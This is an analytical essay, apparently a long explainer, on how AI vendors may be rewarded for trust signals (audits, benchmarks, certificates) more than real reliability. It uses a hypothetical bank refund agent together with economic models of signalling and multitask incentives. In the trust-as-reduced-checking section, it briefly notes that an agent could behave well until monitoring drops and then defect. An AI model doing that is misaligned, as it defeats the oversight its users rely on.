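# Trust signals and real reliability: what AI developers are rewarded for when adoption depends on buyers' trust

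## Trust, trustworthiness and adoption that waits for trust

Trust signals are the certificates, test scores and demonstrations that buyers take as evidence that a product is reliable. They matter when buying AI systems because buyers can rarely find out in advance how often a system will fail, so they have to rely on what the seller can show them. If sales depend on buyers' trust, developers gain from anything that raises it, whether or not it makes the system more reliable.

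Suppose a start-up wants to sell a bank an AI agent, a program that carries out a task of many steps by itself. This one investigates disputed card charges and refunds the wrong ones. The department that would use it is keen, but before anyone signs, the bank's security team asks for a SOC 2 audit report, the vendor's test results and a demonstration on cases that the bank picks. Such requests are fairly ordinary, but they can shock a young company. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals*, describes an advertising campaign aimed at founders who discover that a nearly finished sale depends on an audit they never started. Scytale sells compliance software and profits from founders' fear of losing sales, so the campaign is poor evidence of how many sales fail for this reason.

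The team's list follows the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, a 2023 text from three US regulators. It suggests that a bank review a vendor's SOC reports, certificates and security test results, and check whether the vendor's marketing matches what it can do. The bank should also consider whether a report or certificate is relevant to the activity it is buying. The bank stays responsible for whatever it outsources. Regulators proposed a replacement in September 2026. It would leave banks liable for what their vendors do, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the replacement is final.

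The vendor's folder will contain several kinds of evidence. In an audit, an outsider examines a company's records or controls and reports the findings. A SOC 2 report comes from one kind of audit and contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls, such as the rules on who can access customer data. It does not measure how often the agent refunds the wrong charge. A certification is a statement by a body other than the seller that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare AI models, and the vendor will probably quote scores for the model its agent runs on. The developer of that model, often a different company, may have published a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The demonstration shows the agent working on a handful of cases.

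All of these are trust signals. From here on, the term means anything a buyer can observe and takes as evidence of trustworthiness, whether or not it is good evidence.

### Trust as reduced checking

The security team ultimately has to decide how closely the bank must watch the agent once it is running. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, define trust as reduced monitoring, meaning that if I trust you, I don't have to keep checking what you do. They trace the idea to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw trust as sparing people the effort of working out every way an interaction could go. Trust here means a buyer's willingness to rely on a system without checking each result.

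Their model shows why anyone would take that risk. Two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates or defects in every round. Checking what the other player did costs ε. A trusting player checks every round until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber the defections by some threshold. After that it checks only with probability p, so its average cost per round drops from ε to pε. A bank that reviews every refund for the first few months and one in ten afterwards has cut its checking costs by nine-tenths. A saving of that kind must be much of the reason many buyers want an agent at all.

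The model also includes a strategy that exploits the trusting player by cooperating up to the threshold and defecting in every round after it. In a long game, the trusting player takes 1/p rounds on average to catch the first defection, where p is the chance that it checks a given round. If it checks one round in ten, the first bad result it sees is, on average, the tenth. This delay can matter even if an AI agent isn't scheming. The cases only have to change after the trial period, because the bank based its trust on a record from before the change.

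Perret and colleagues also find a benefit in checking less. When players sometimes defect by accident, a trusting player overlooks many of the slips, so cooperation survives where retaliating against each one would have ended it. This is good for two players who both want to cooperate, but less good for the cardholder whose refund was mishandled in one of those slips.

Some philosophers argue that real trust requires good will or commitment from the trusted party, so people can rely on a machine but never trust it, as Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. This objection changes little for a bank, which has to decide whether to rely on the machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier draws a similar distinction in *AI and Trust* between trusting a friend's intentions and the "social trust" people place in strangers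 and services. The bank needs social trust, which comes down to reliability and predictability.

There is also a practical reason to define trust by checking rather than by people's stated attitudes. Everett and colleagues describe studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, and others in which people called AI advisers untrustworthy but still let the advice change their judgements.

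Adoption is trust-gated when it proceeds only once buyers, or those who buy for them, trust the product enough. How far AI sales in general are trust-gated is debatable, but the bank's purchase clearly is. Even so, the bank could adopt the product in a limited way before trusting it. Under the 2023 guidance, a bank that cannot get the information it wants may add its own controls or monitoring, or choose another vendor. The bank might therefore install the agent and have a clerk approve every refund. The vendor would then have a small contract, but it would not get the large one, with the agent handling refunds unattended, until the bank trusted the agent.

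### Well-placed trust

Trustworthiness is how reliably a system does what people rely on it to do, under the conditions in which they use it. It is a property of the system in use, whereas trust belongs to the buyer, and either can exist without the other. In her lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each case. Some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine because they believed it was more dangerous than measles. They were wrong, and their refusal exposed their own and other people's children to the disease. Savers handed billions to Bernard Madoff, whose investment business was a fraud. Many of those who trusted Madoff were professionals whose job was to know better, so a procurement department's approval of a product is not proof that it is reliable.

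People have trusted AI systems both too much and too little. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, recall the lawyers who filed court papers full of citations that an AI system had invented. Everett and colleagues note that trust falls quickly once people see an algorithm make a mistake, above all on a task they consider easy. A system with a good overall record could therefore lose its users over one simple mistake. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on AI coding tools, gives the usual terms for the results, which are misuse when people trust too much and disuse when they trust too little.

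This is why O'Neill rejects the common ambition to raise trust, calling it "a stupid aim" in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, which means judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. By that standard, a trust signal is useful to buyers only if it leads them to turn some products down. A certificate that makes every buyer more willing to sign, whatever the product, raises trust without helping buyers tell a good agent from a bad one.

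O'Neill adds that a seller cannot build trust directly, because trust is the buyer's to give. But a seller can be trustworthy and offer evidence of it that a non-expert can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions, which she considers very good evidence because the shop has made itself vulnerable to the customer. Other people's trust is not evidence of this kind, and she rejects an advertisement's claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

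She also remarks, in the auditing lecture, that misplaced trust doesn't benefit those who place it but can be valuable to "those in the business of duping others". An untrustworthy claim fails as soon as people see through it, so whoever makes one has to disguise it. A buyer should therefore expect a bad product to come with much the same kinds of documents as a good one.

### Reliable at what, where and in which version

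O'Neill says that if someone asks whether you trust primary school teachers, the sensible reply is "To do what?" She would trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Everett and colleagues argue that research on AI should likewise ask which AI people trust, and to do what. They cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI in personnel decisions, so a vendor of refund agents can learn almost nothing from the overall figure.

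*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI system as the belief that it will keep to a particular contract, stated or implied, in a particular context. In one of its examples, a model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those it was trained on and badly on samples with rarer features, although the contract looks the same in both cases. In another, a credit-scoring model is right only half the time overall, no better than a coin toss, but is right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. A loan officer who knows which groups those are can place some trust in the model when scoring them. Users in both examples need to know where the model is reliable, and they can't learn that from its average accuracy.

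The reliability of the bank's agent therefore depends on the task, the setting and the version. An agent that explains fees correctly may not decide refunds correctly, and one that handles household customers' disputes well may handle business accounts badly. The vendor can also replace the underlying model after the bank has signed, leaving the bank with test results for a product no longer in use.

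Banks have noticed the last problem, and in *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (May 2026), the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups reported that fast technical change has made one-off checks less effective on their own. The groups want continuous monitoring and regulators' support for certification. *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), a draft plan for such a certificate, would have each certificate state its scope, the standard applied, the assessment date, the renewal cycle and any limitations. It describes the certificate as a "green light to consider" a vendor, and expressly not as a guarantee.

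Calling an AI system "trustworthy" without naming the task, setting or version leaves out everything a certificate of trustworthiness would have to state. The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI divide the term into seven requirements, including robustness, privacy and transparency. Jacovi and colleagues treat these requirements as sources of separate contracts, each needing its own kind of test. A system can meet one contract while violating another.

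### Who decides, and what they can see

In large organisations, the people who decide on a purchase often won't use the product. Procurement and security teams work mainly from documents. McKenzie (2026) observes in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for AI systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Banks often lack the bargaining power to get information or audit rights from the dominant cloud and AI suppliers, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's report. Procurement and security teams also weigh questions that testing an agent's ability would not settle. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) lists the limits of what the bank delegates, the consequences of an error, and who can step in.

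Insurers act as gatekeepers more indirectly, since a bank that cannot insure against an agent's mistakes may limit what the agent does. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies leave large gaps in cover. The percentage is probably so high largely because there were few such lawsuits in 2021. The gaps in cover are more relevant to a bank deciding what to let an agent do.

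Government agencies buy AI systems and also supervise other buyers. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve issued new guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. They left out generative and agentic AI, which they considered too new and fast-changing. The security team therefore has no official method for validating the agent, yet an examiner may still ask how it chose the vendor. Under the draft certificate plan, examiners would accept a bank's reliance on a certificate when it takes on a vendor. A bank would then have a reason to want the certificate even if it learned nothing about refunds from it.

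Consumers have no security team to vet products for them. O'Neill's intelligent shopper, who knows little about computers, relies on the specification, the brand name and the guarantee. With AI products, the specification may lack detail, since developers decide what to disclose. Carson and colleagues complain that the large AI companies market their systems as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their failures.

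Unlike the bank, the developer knows which tests the agent failed, which results it left out of the brochure and what it plans to change next month. But it doesn't know the bank's customers or what a wrong refund costs there, and regulators note in their guidance that an activity critical to one bank may not be critical to another. The agent's reliability at that bank depends on facts from both sides, but most of the folder comes from the developer alone. The demonstration could draw on facts from both if the bank itself picks the cases from its own disputed charges.

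## The argument that trust-dependent sales reward signals

The vendor of the refund agent has a few engineers and perhaps three months before the bank decides. The engineers can make the agent wrong less often, or they can improve the folder of evidence that the bank's security team will read. An argument with four premises concludes that the folder will get more of their time than the bank would like:

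1. Adoption depends on buyers' trust.
2. Buyers cannot observe reliability directly, so they go by signals.
3. Developers can raise some signals more cheaply than they can raise reliability.
4. Developers put effort where it pays.

Conclusion: effort shifts from reliability to signals.

The argument doesn't require vendors to lie. A vendor can spend a month honestly preparing for an audit, but it hasn't spent that month on refunds. The conclusion compares what developers do now with what they would do if buyers could see the failure rate itself, so it doesn't imply that products get worse over time. Each premise is true to some degree, so an objection to one usually makes the predicted shift smaller without eliminating it.

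### Does adoption wait for trust?

The best-known evidence that adoption doesn't depend on trust comes from an annual survey of programmers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, while the share who trusted the output to be accurate fell from 40% to 29%, according to Stack Overflow's *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS*. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives the fall as 43% to 33%, so the exact level is unclear, but both sources show a drop of about ten points. The 84% includes people who only planned to use AI, but actual use also rose, from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

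Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) changed the answers respondents could choose from, so its results aren't comparable with the previous year's. They seem to reverse the trend, with more than 87% of respondents having some trust in AI output, against 31% the year before, but most of the 87% attached conditions. Of 14,304 respondents, 48.0% trust AI when they can easily verify the output, which more or less means they don't trust it. Another 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions. Only 6.6% trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

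Coding tools could spread without much trust because checking their output is often easy. A programmer can read the code or run it, and throw it away if it fails. So the surveys refute the broad premise that people adopt AI only once they trust it, but not the narrower version, in which people first use AI under supervision and hand over consequential work only once they trust it.

The 2026 survey offers some support for the narrower version. Among those who use AI in development, 67% generate code in areas they know well and 61% debug with it, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The last figure may be low partly because many programmers never run live systems. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, says in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that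 adoption has moved faster than confidence and that the gap affects how quickly AI can scale. Stack Overflow has a commercial interest in this view because it sells verified technical knowledge as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

The survey data are also rough. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. A larger problem is that programmers often aren't the buyers. An employer may have bought the tool after its security team approved the vendor's documents, and then told everyone to use it. The purchase would then have depended on the buyer's trust, which a survey of programmers wouldn't measure.

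Buyers also adopt AI products for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) describes how Amazon built the models of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, into its cloud service, which made them easy to use for companies that already kept their data there. An IBM executive told Kahn that a coding product built only on Claude would probably have cost too much. Customers may also stay with a product long after they stop trusting it, because they are used to it and find it painful to leave. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has called changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost", in a remark that O'Reilly published after users protested at losing an older version of ChatGPT.

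Trust is one of several selling points for a coding assistant, since customers who check everything it produces still pay for it. A third of the programmers who use AI daily use it for four or more hours a day. The argument applies much more closely to vendors of agents meant to work unattended.

### What buyers can find out for themselves

The fall in programmers' trust poses a second problem for the argument. Stack Overflow suggests that by then people had used the tools long enough to recognise answers that sound plausible but are wrong. If so, users were observing the tools' reliability directly and rating it lower, regardless of the marketing.

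Companies also learn from use. Kahn reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office software but switched to Claude for spreadsheets and presentations after finding that Claude handled them better. Bad experience also affects revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of three successive Claude models and a strong competing model from OpenAI. This is one commentator's reading, and 45% is still fast growth, but it suggests that buyers of general-purpose models notice quality within months.

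A pilot can do the same for the bank before it signs. Suppose the security team tests two agents on 100 disputed charges whose right answers it already knows. One agent fails 20% of the time and the other 10%, so they will make about 20 and 10 mistakes. If the bank rejects any agent that makes 15 or more, its chance of misjudging each agent is less than one in ten. The bank could not learn as much about refunds from any certificate with so little effort.

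Pilots are much less useful for detecting rare failures. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the bank would need roughly 3,000 consecutive cases without such a mistake. The pilot would also need to resemble later use, with the same model version and mix of customers. Chandrasekar describes companies whose pilot teams adopted AI enthusiastically but which ran into difficulties when they tried to extend it.

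Someone also has to notice the mistake. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares transport with social media. After a crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, even researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, so users learn little from experience. Some AI products fall between these two cases. Kahn reports that a system built around Claude cut the time the drug maker Novo Nordisk took to compile clinical trial reports from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. The company could see the time saved immediately, but an error deep in a long report may take much longer to find.

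So buyers can observe reliability where failures are frequent, visible and quick to appear. Otherwise they depend on signals, most heavily at the first purchase, before they have any experience with the product.

### Cheap signals and expensive ones

Reliability often takes a lot of work to improve. The vendor of the refund agent would have to collect failed cases, find out why they failed, change the system and check that the change hasn't broken something else. It could improve the writing in its test report in an afternoon. The premise is only that *some* signals take less work to improve than reliability does, which is hard to deny.

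The market for third-party checks on AI, which are supposed to be harder to fake, is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a plan for expanding that market, describes the quality of the services on sale as "currently unclear". Buyers find it difficult to judge the quality of AI assurance certifications, and when the government wrote the roadmap no issuer had accreditation from UKAS, the national body that checks certifiers. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A vendor can also buy a review while limiting what the reviewer sees. Assurance firms told the government that they struggle to get the information they need, because the companies under review may fear for their trade secrets or put commercial delivery first.

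Some signals do resist this, because an unreliable seller finds them harder to produce than a reliable one does. If the bank picks the test cases from its own records and keeps them secret until the test, the vendor's easiest way to do well is probably to have a good agent. O'Neill's no-questions refund on socks is another example. A high price alone is not enough. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost, according to the UK government. That expense keeps out small firms, including careful ones, but a large firm can afford it even if it is careless.

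The harm done by signals that are easy to produce therefore depends on what buyers accept. A vendor gains nothing from a polished report if the buyer's security team ignores it.

### Rewarding one task when two matter

Economists and management scholars studied this problem long before anyone sold AI agents. Kerr (1975), in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, collected cases in which organisations reward one behaviour while hoping for another. Universities hope that professors will teach well but promote them mainly for research, so professors who respond by neglecting their students are doing what the university rewards. Kerr argues that this happens partly because managers like simple, visible measures, and the behaviour they hope for is often hard to see.

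Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, for example, may drill them on what the test covers and spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which it leaves out. The employer has to choose how large a bonus to attach to the measured task. The best bonus is proportional to

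B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ describes how much harder the unmeasured task becomes when the worker puts more into the measured one, and C₂₂ how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Their ratio is the amount of unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort. The formula therefore subtracts what the employer loses on one task from what it gains on the other. If the loss is larger, the employer should pay no bonus at all, even though it can measure the first task perfectly well. A flat salary may get better work.

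The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If C₁₂ is zero, rewarding one task does no damage to the other. At a large AI developer, marketing rarely competes with engineering for money. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, so its marketing budget takes little from its engineers. Its researchers' time and its computing power are scarcer, and a month spent tuning a model for a public benchmark uses both. At a start-up with a handful of engineers, nearly all tasks compete with one another.

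In an invented example, a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between reliability (x) and presentation (y). Its product fails 20% of the time if x is 0, and each unit of x lowers that rate by one percentage point. Buyers can't see the failure rate, only a score of 50 + 2x + 5y, and they buy if the score reaches 80.

Presentation earns five points per unit and reliability earns two. A developer can pass with the fewest units by spending six on presentation and none on reliability, which gives a score of 50 + 30 = 80. Its product sells but fails 20% of the time. A developer that spends all ten units on reliability scores 50 + 20 = 70, so buyers refuse its product even though it fails half as often.

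Swapping the weights makes the score 50 + 5x + 2y. Six units of reliability are then enough to pass, and the product that sells fails 14% of the time. The developers, their costs and the pass mark are unchanged.

| Effort on reliability (x) | Effort on presentation (y) | Failures | Score if presentation counts more | Score if reliability counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20% | 80, bought | 62, refused |
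| 6 | 0 | 14% | 62, refused | 80, bought |
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 70, refused | 100, bought |
| 6 | 4 | 14% | 82, bought | 88, bought |

The last row shows a developer that cares about reliability but also needs income. Even under the bad score, it can pass with a product that fails 14% of the time if it uses all ten units. The bad score doesn't force developers to sell a product that fails 20% of the time, but it allows them to, and selling that product takes the fewest units.

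In the same example, suppose buyers raise the pass mark from 80 to 90 while presentation still counts for more. A developer using all ten units can now put at most 3⅓ of them into reliability and still pass, so the most reliable product that passes fails 16.7% of the time, up from 13.3%. At a pass mark of 100, only a developer that puts all ten units into presentation can sell, and the failure rate returns to 20%. If the weights were swapped, a pass mark of 100 would require all ten units to go into reliability. Demanding more evidence of trustworthiness can therefore make products better or worse, depending on what the evidence measures.

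Real buyers have less control than Holmström and Milgrom's employer, who designs the pay scheme. A single bank can decide how much weight to give a public benchmark or an audit, but not what the benchmark tests or what the auditor examines. Ignoring the result is the bank's equivalent of paying a flat salary.

### What failures cost the developer

The example stops at the sale, but much of a developer's incentive to be reliable comes afterwards. Suppose each unit of effort costs the developer one unit of money, and each percentage point of failures costs it an amount *s* in compensation, lawsuits and lost renewals. Presentation counts for more than reliability in the score, and the pass mark is 80. A unit of reliability costs 1 and saves *s*. It also adds two points to the score, which lets the developer cut 0.4 units of presentation, so its net cost is 0.6 − *s*. If *s* is below 0.6, the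 developer does best by spending nothing on reliability. If *s* is above 0.6, the best choice is 6⅔ units of reliability and 3⅓ of presentation, and failures fall to 13.3%. The switch is this abrupt only because every relationship in the example is linear.

Failures therefore need only cost the developer enough to make up the difference between what reliability costs and what it earns through the score. This objection is compatible with the premise that developers put effort where it is profitable, but it may undermine the conclusion, because liability changes which efforts are profitable.

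For the refund agent, *s* could be quite low. The bank answers to regulators for the agent's mistakes, so the vendor pays for a wrong refund only if its contract with the bank requires this. Reputation helps only if other banks hear about the failures, and a bank is unlikely to publicise that it has refunded the wrong customers for months. Self-driving cars are at the other extreme. Regulators can revoke a licence after a crash, and Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo.

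People also do good work that nobody rewards. Holmström and Milgrom allowed for this by assuming that a worker on a flat salary puts some effort into both tasks anyway. Engineers who would be ashamed to ship a bad agent do constrain a vendor, though it is hard to say how much. A company can also write such motives into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty leaves the company a lot of discretion, however. Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as making clear that the company won't slow its development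 of frontier models unless the whole industry does. Because a prospectus has to reassure investors, it may understate what the company would give up, but it is still a fair guide to what investors want to hear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to accept that developers follow incentives. He told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to make money from users' attention, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. He said selling to businesses aligns incentives better with safety.

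### The view that markets reward safety

Amodei's remark starts from the same premise but leads to the opposite conclusion. If large customers won't hand over important work until they trust a product, then trust is worth a great deal of money, and the surest way to keep it is to make a product that deserves it. A vendor with polished documents and a bad agent wins one contract but loses the renewal. A competitor with a better agent keeps its customers, gets more of their work and can charge more for it, and the profits pay for further improvements. On this view, safety is profitable because adoption depends on trust, and a market in which buyers trusted everything would be far more dangerous.

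Anthropic has staked its business on something like this. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told Kahn, describing "synergies" between safety research and products that companies want. Kate Jensen, who runs its operations in the Americas, said many customers choose Claude because it does what they ask. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure, and Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view. This position accepts that sales depend on trust and that developers pursue revenue, but holds that buyers can observe reliability.

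Anthropic's sales are weaker evidence than they look. By Kahn's own account, Claude won business customers largely because it was better than its competitors at tasks they cared about, above all writing code, and the partnership with Amazon helped. Much of what Anthropic means by safety is resistance to misuse, which is different from getting refunds right. Some of the commercial benefit may also have come from talking about safety. Fortune (2026) argues that Amodei's public warnings and the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing the risks of more powerful models, worked on an audience of mainly engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors. Warnings and published policies are trust signals too, so a company could succeed through them whether or not the four-premise argument is right. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei himself became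 concerned while at OpenAI that market incentives, combined with the gains from using more data and computing power, could undermine safety.

The UK government agrees that buyers can't judge AI systems unaided. Its roadmap proposes that independent firms do it for them, which would "increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". The government hopes to make the third premise false by training and certifying the people who carry out the checks until a vendor can't get a good report without a good system. Demand for such reports is growing. techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence and that procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts, though as a trade association with a seat in the government's project, it has reason to stress the demand. Growing demand for reports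 of unclear quality is also the condition under which raising the pass mark made the invented products worse. The roadmap's benefit therefore comes only if the checks improve before buyers start to rely on them. The government also describes success largely in terms of confidence, adoption and the size of the assurance industry, all of which could rise without any system failing less often.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this argument. They expect organisations to give an AI system consequential work only after it has performed reliably in less critical settings, so that buyers see its failures while they still do little harm. "Market success has been strongly correlated with safety," they write of self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving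 unit, which was notoriously lax. They believe the relationship is causal. However, the sample is four companies, and one of them, Tesla, had also been aggressive but had not yet suffered much for it when they wrote. The threat of losing a licence was also part of the cause, so the example is better evidence that regulated markets reward safety than that markets do so alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same. They list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation among the industries in which companies competed by neglecting safety. In each, companies could leave others to bear the consequences of accidents, and consumers found safety hard to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, depending largely on whether people can trace a harm to the product. They therefore disagree with the four-premise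 argument mostly about how often buyers and regulators can see failures.

The bank may learn about some of the refund agent's mistakes and not others. If the agent rejects a valid claim, the cardholder will probably complain, and the bank will hear about the mistake within days, but a cardholder who receives money by mistake has no reason to call.

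## When a signal tells buyers something

Used-car sellers usually know which cars are bad, and buyers usually don't. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this difference in knowledge can stop a market from working even if every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

In Akerlof's example, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so all the cars should change hands. Suppose the going price is 1. Only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. A buyer values that car at 0.75 and won't pay 1 for it. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them. At any price p up to 2, the cars on offer are worth an average of 0.75p to buyers, so no car is sold. The market fails because owners know more than buyers, not because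 quality is uncertain. If owners knew as little as buyers, they would value an average car at 1 and buyers would value it at 1.5, so every car could sell at a price in between.

Something similar could happen with refund agents. Banks that can't tell good agents from bad ones will pay the price of an average one, which may not cover a careful vendor's costs. A vendor that improves its agent also raises the average quality that banks expect from all vendors, so its competitors get most of the benefit. Akerlof counts the loss of honest sellers from the market as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

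Most markets survive anyway, and Akerlof lists some institutions that help them. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Licences and diplomas certify skill, though a diploma does little for able pupils if employers don't trust the school. These are all trust signals, but Akerlof says little about when buyers can believe them.

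### Signals that cost bad sellers more

Employers can't see how productive applicants are, but they can see their education. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that education can distinguish productive applicants only if they need less money, time or effort to get it than others do. If it is equally demanding for everyone, everyone makes the same choice and employers learn nothing from it.

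In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 each and a second group produces 2. Education up to level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else. Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, because reaching it costs the first group more than the extra pay and the second group less. Education doesn't make anyone more productive here. A threshold of 1.9 sorts no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the second group much more.

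The same reasoning applies to certificates. Let B be the extra profit a seller makes if buyers trust it. A certificate separates reliable sellers from unreliable ones if it costs the reliable ones at most B and the unreliable ones more than B. Suppose it costs a reliable seller 60, mostly for the audit, and an unreliable one 140, because it first has to repair or disguise its faults. If B is 100, the reliable seller gains 40 and the unreliable one would lose 40. Only the reliable seller gets the certificate, so buyers can believe it. If B is 150, the reliable seller gains 90 and the unreliable one gains 10, so both get the certificate and buyers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

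The audit and its costs are the same in both cases, but in the second, more sales depend on the result. A certificate that was informative when a few cautious customers asked for it can therefore stop being informative once every bank requires it, and its good early record won't show this. The certifier could respond by making the process harder. If that raises both costs by a quarter, to 75 and 175, the certificate separates the vendors again at a B of 150, but the reliable vendor pays more for the same result.

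The difference in cost also has to come from the quality the buyer cares about. Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A SOC 2 report probably costs less for a vendor whose security controls are already good, but it costs no more for a vendor whose agent refunds the wrong charges than for one whose agent refunds the right ones.

Buyers may keep demanding a signal after it has stopped being informative. In one of Spence's equilibria, employers assume that anyone without the required education is unproductive. As long as the education isn't too burdensome, all applicants get it, so employers never see evidence against their assumption. Similarly, a bank that turns away every vendor without a SOC 2 report never finds out how those vendors would have performed.

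### Reading a certificate with Bayes' rule

B can differ between sellers. A reliable vendor whose customers already vouch for it might gain only 40 from a certificate, while an unknown vendor with a bad agent gains 150. If the certificate costs the reliable vendor 60 and the bad one 140, only the bad one buys it. This is adverse selection, a term Akerlof takes from insurance, where raising premiums leaves insurers with the customers who are most certain they will need to claim. Researchers have also measured it among websites that display trust seals.

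Bayes' rule shows how much adverse selection matters to a buyer reading a certificate. Suppose 1,000 vendors sell refund agents and half of them are reliable. The certifier passes 90% of reliable applicants and 60% of unreliable ones. If every vendor applies, 450 reliable and 300 unreliable vendors pass, so a certified vendor is reliable with probability 450/750, or 60%. The certificate modestly raises the buyer's estimate, which was 50% without it.

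Now suppose the test is as strict as before, but only 30% of the reliable vendors apply, compared with 70% of the unreliable ones.

| | Reliable | Unreliable | Share reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 135 | 210 | 39% |
| Applied and failed | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| Never applied | 350 | 150 | 70% |

A certified vendor now has a 39% chance of being reliable, so the bank would do better to pick a vendor at random. It would do better still to pick one without a certificate, since 365 of those 655 vendors (56%) are reliable. If the certifier also published the names of the vendors that failed, the bank could avoid them and choose among those that never applied.

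The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a certified vendor is reliable are the starting odds, multiplied by the ratio of the pass rates and by the ratio of the application rates:

1 × (0.9 / 0.6) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.64

Odds of 0.64 to 1 are a probability of 39%. With these pass rates, the certificate is evidence of reliability only if unreliable vendors are less than 1.5 times as likely to apply as reliable ones. A security team therefore can't judge the certificate by studying the standard alone, because its value as evidence also depends on who applies.

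### Why silence doesn't always give bad sellers away

A bank could try to do without certifiers by asking each vendor for its failure rate and assuming the worst of any vendor that won't give it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that this works under certain conditions.

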